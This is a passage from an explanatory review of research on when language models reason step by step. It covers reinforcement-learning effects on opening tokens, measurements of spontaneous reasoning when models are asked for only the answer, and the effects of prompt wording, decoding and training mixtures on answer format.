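| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The opening accounts for all of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, but only about half of it on the hardest competition problems. For Qwen3-14B, two tokens matched reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 too. That model's reinforcement learning ran for only 300 steps, which may have been too short for it to learn much else.

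Unlike the 2024 experiment, this one sampled answers at temperature 0.6 and used a prompt that already asked for step-by-step work, so the choice was partly between better and worse kinds of worked solution. Still, the published probabilities show how greedy decoding could miss the better opening. Averaged over 100 problems, the most probable first token was a full stop with a single line break, at 38%. A full stop with a paragraph break had 25%, and the complete two-token opening had 14%. Reinforcement learning raised that 14% to 65%, enough for greedy decoding to choose the opening on a typical problem.

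Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' predictions at each position of the same answers. The differences were largest at the first two tokens and small afterwards. When the original model continued an opening written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

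*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes only a few choices, but these occur where the model is most uncertain, which need not be at the start. A small add-on, trained on 100 problems to imitate the reinforcement-trained model, matched its accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. *Well Begun, Half Done* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from focusing reinforcement learning on the opening tokens. This shows that openings are a good place to train, but it doesn't rule out improvements to the rest of the solution.

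### Where an opening gets its effect

In Olmo's later pre-training data, 83% of the artificial reasoning traces begin with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the word's effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of those data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the forced opening word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

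"Okay" still worked as well, with 38.3%, probably because the model had learned the association before the edited stage of training. The edit to the data left the underlying skill intact but made the model about 300,000 times less likely to write the word itself in that position, lowering the probability from 0.15 to about 0.0000005.

A fixed opening may have an unusually strong effect in models like Olmo, whose training data contain many artificial traces that start alike. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B. But Luo and colleagues more than doubled the same model's greedy accuracy on GSM8K by trying several first tokens on each question, so a model can have hidden solutions even when no single opening reveals them all.

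## Current models asked for the answer alone

PaLM-2's greedy answers were usually short, even when the model could have produced a worked solution. Many newer models write out their steps even when instructed not to. Post-training is one likely reason. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) notes that post-training makes models such as Llama 3.1 write out their reasoning by default, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points to the many worked examples in instruction-tuning data.

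Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often this happens. They tested 29 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. All 29 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. They switched off any built-in reasoning mode.

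### Three conditions and the measure w

Each model answered the same questions in three conditions:

- **Chain of thought:** the prompt asks the model to think step by step.
- **Requested answer:** the prompt asks for the final answer alone, without any working.
- **Forced answer:** the prompt is the same as for a requested answer, but the program writes the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens.

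Ariel and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They held back a fourth test, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used greedy decoding and 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which differed in wording and layout.

The main measure, w, is the share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. It counts greedy answers to many different prompts, so it differs from the probability of a long answer under sampling. It also differs from the mixture weight p, which describes training data.

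### How often the answers were long

The average w was 43% on both mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. The table shows the average and some individual models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 29 models | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 8% | 20% |
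| Ministral 3 8B | 0.5% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 0.3% | 11% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10% | 39% | 11% |
| Qwen4-Max | 76% | 76% | 39% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Llama model gave long answers more often than the smaller one on GSM8K but less often on MATH-500, and the largest Mistral model almost never gave them on GSM8K. The type of question matters, but its effect differs between models. Llama 3.1 70B gave long answers about five times as often on GSM8K as on MATH-500, while Ministral 3 8B gave them almost only on MATH-500.

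These values show that p differs between prompts. In the parity experiments, all prompts look alike to the model, so greedy decoding gives either all short answers or all long ones, and w would be 0% or 100%. A value such as 41% is possible only if the model treats some prompts differently.

### What the long answers contained

A long answer doesn't have to contain reasoning, so Ariel and colleagues used another language model to check 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step towards the result that the question didn't already state. The model's labels agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

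At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step, compared with 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Multiplying the shares for long answers by w suggests that the models reasoned in writing in about 27%, 29% and 14% of all requested answers. For Qwen4-Max, all 80 long mathematics answers in the sample contained reasoning.

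The long answers were also much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% with chain of thought. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

If long requested answers are about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers (accuracy C) and short ones about as accurate as forced answers (accuracy F), a model's requested accuracy is roughly wC + (1 − w)F. This is the formula for the sampled accuracy of a parity model, with w in place of p. Asking for steps then improves on the requested answers by only

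$$C-\bigl[wC+(1-w)F\bigr]=(1-w)(C-F).$$

When asked for only the answers to the MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max still gave long answers 79% of the time. Chain of thought gained it 16.0 percentage points over forced answers and 2.7 points over requested answers, where the formula predicts 3.4. Someone who compared chain of thought only with requested answers would conclude that written reasoning hardly helps this model.

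Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning when asked for a direct answer. On the three main benchmarks, forcing a direct answer instead of requesting one changed which model gained more from chain of thought in 18% to 21% of model pairs.

The approximation does not always work. On HotpotQA, many correct answers are long names, and only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. Forcing can also change a model's accuracy for other reasons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 prompts but scored 50.7% with forced answers and 36.2% with requested ones.

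### Difficulty, wording and examples

Models gave long answers more often on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty for one model by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11 on both GSM8K and MATH-500. The odds are therefore 2.3 times as high for a question that 90% of the other models get wrong as for one that 10% get wrong, which would raise a 30% chance of a long answer to about 50%.

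Wording had a much larger effect. When the GSM8K prompt didn't mention working, almost every answer was long. When it ended with "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of answers were still long. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested, so the wording hardly affected how well the models answered directly. The wording changed how often they reasoned, and requested accuracy rose and fell with that frequency.

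Putting five example questions, each followed only by its answer, before the GSM8K question lowered w from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy on requested answers fell by 5.7 points on average, although the same examples raised accuracy on forced answers by 2.9 points. The examples therefore helped the models answer directly but suppressed reasoning that would have helped more.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with built-in reasoning switched off, or set to minimal where the provider didn't allow that, and measured how often a visible reasoning step came before the answer.

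| Type of question | No further instruction | Told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Two Qwen3 models produced about three quarters of the outputs in the study, so these averages mostly reflect those two models. The three types of question also come from different tests, which could differ in ways other than question type.

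To control for that, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in three forms for Qwen3-32B, without telling it to skip the reasoning. It showed reasoning in 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended ones, but only 37% of those that proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. The model also gave the answer alone on 95.5% of four-option questions in the humanities, but on 36.4% of those in science and mathematics.

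Difficulty and question type may have an effect because the training data contain more worked solutions to hard and open-ended questions, though neither study could check this. The threshold formula r/(q + r) offers another possible explanation, because uncertainty about the result makes r smaller. This seems less likely because the prompts in both studies asked for the answer in a box. If short answers begin by opening the box, it acts like the marker in the multiplication data, and uncertainty about the result should have little effect on the format.

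### Sampling and greedy decoding agree

Ariel and colleagues also tested whether the decoding rule affected w. They reran five models on MATH-500 at temperature 0.7, with one sample per question under each of four templates. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral NeMo, Phi-3-medium and Qwen3-14B.

Averaged over the five models, w changed by 0.0 points (95% interval −0.8 to 0.8). The gain from chain of thought fell by 0.2 points when measured against requested answers and by 0.7 points when measured against forced ones, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

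Parity models behave very differently. At p = 0.25, a calibrated model would give long answers 24% of the time at temperature 0.7 and never under greedy decoding. At p = 0.40, the figures would be 46% and 100%.

In these current models, the prompt probably determines the format almost completely, with nearly all the probability on a long answer for some combinations of question and wording and on a short one for others. Sampling and greedy decoding would then agree on the format for almost every prompt. They diverge in the parity models of Tsilivis and colleagues because the prompts there contain no cues about which format to use. For a current model, the relevant p would then be the share of long traces among training answers to similar prompts, not their share of the whole corpus.

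The temperature experiment alone doesn't prove this, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Suppose that at temperature 0.7 half of the prompts have an 80% chance of a long answer and the other half a 20% chance. Greedy decoding and sampling would both give w = 50%, although sampling would change the format of one answer in five. The published change in w is an average over five models, so changes could also cancel out between models. A temperature of 0.7 also favours the more probable format. If one token decides the format, a 90/10 split at temperature 1 becomes about 96/4 at 0.7.

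*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides independent support. It measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by averaging the entropy of the model's predictions over an answer and taking the exponential. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A branching factor of 1.2 is about as uncertain as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%.

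*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing a single token early in an answer, such as "Okay" to "To", greatly changed both the length and the accuracy of answers on GSM8K and MATH-500.

Yang and colleagues also found that decoding settings matter less after post-training, though not equally for every model. On multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, the pre-trained Llama 3 70B scored 14.5 points lower with the worst of four sampling settings than with the default, while its instruction-tuned version scored only 2.6 points lower. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B still lost 12.5 points. Because the prompts included worked examples, these tests measured how stable the reasoning was, not whether the models would reason step by step unprompted.

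One small observation points the other way. Ariel and colleagues sent 20 of the answer-only prompts to Qwen4-Max twice at temperature 0, where slight numerical differences on the provider's computers can still change the output. For three prompts, one answer was longer than 16 tokens and the other wasn't. This suggests that some prompts lie close to the boundary between the formats, but 20 prompts are too few to estimate how many. Sampling each prompt many times and counting how often both formats appear would test this directly.

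### The unknown training mixture

The developers haven't disclosed their training mixtures, so the share of long traces in training, p, is unknown for each of these values of w. Without p, there is no way to check whether the format changes at a threshold.

A second difficulty is that post-training can make long answers more common, through either fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. Ariel and colleagues did not test pre-trained versions of the models for comparison. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a low w could mean that a model saw few long traces for similar questions or that it learned to obey requests for a bare answer.

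In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues show how strongly post-training alone can affect answer length. They fine-tuned copies of the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 mathematics examples. One copy was trained only on ordinary solutions, and its answers on MATH-500 averaged 430 tokens. Another was trained on a mixture of ordinary solutions and much longer reasoning, with a control token to select between them. Its answers still averaged 2,971 tokens with the long reasoning switched off.

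The ordinary solutions in these data can include steps, so the experiment compares moderate reasoning with very long reasoning, rather than reasoning with bare answers. It still shows that a cue in the prompt may only partly separate two formats, unlike the length token in the experiment on sums. With reasoning switched off, answers became shorter when the researchers used more training data or a larger share of ordinary solutions.

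The order of training also affected the length of answers with reasoning switched off. In a run with 20,000 examples that started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, shuffling the two kinds of data together led to answers of 2,214 tokens. Training on the long reasoning first and the mixture afterwards reduced this to 870. The parity analysis has no equivalent effect, because p stays the same throughout training.
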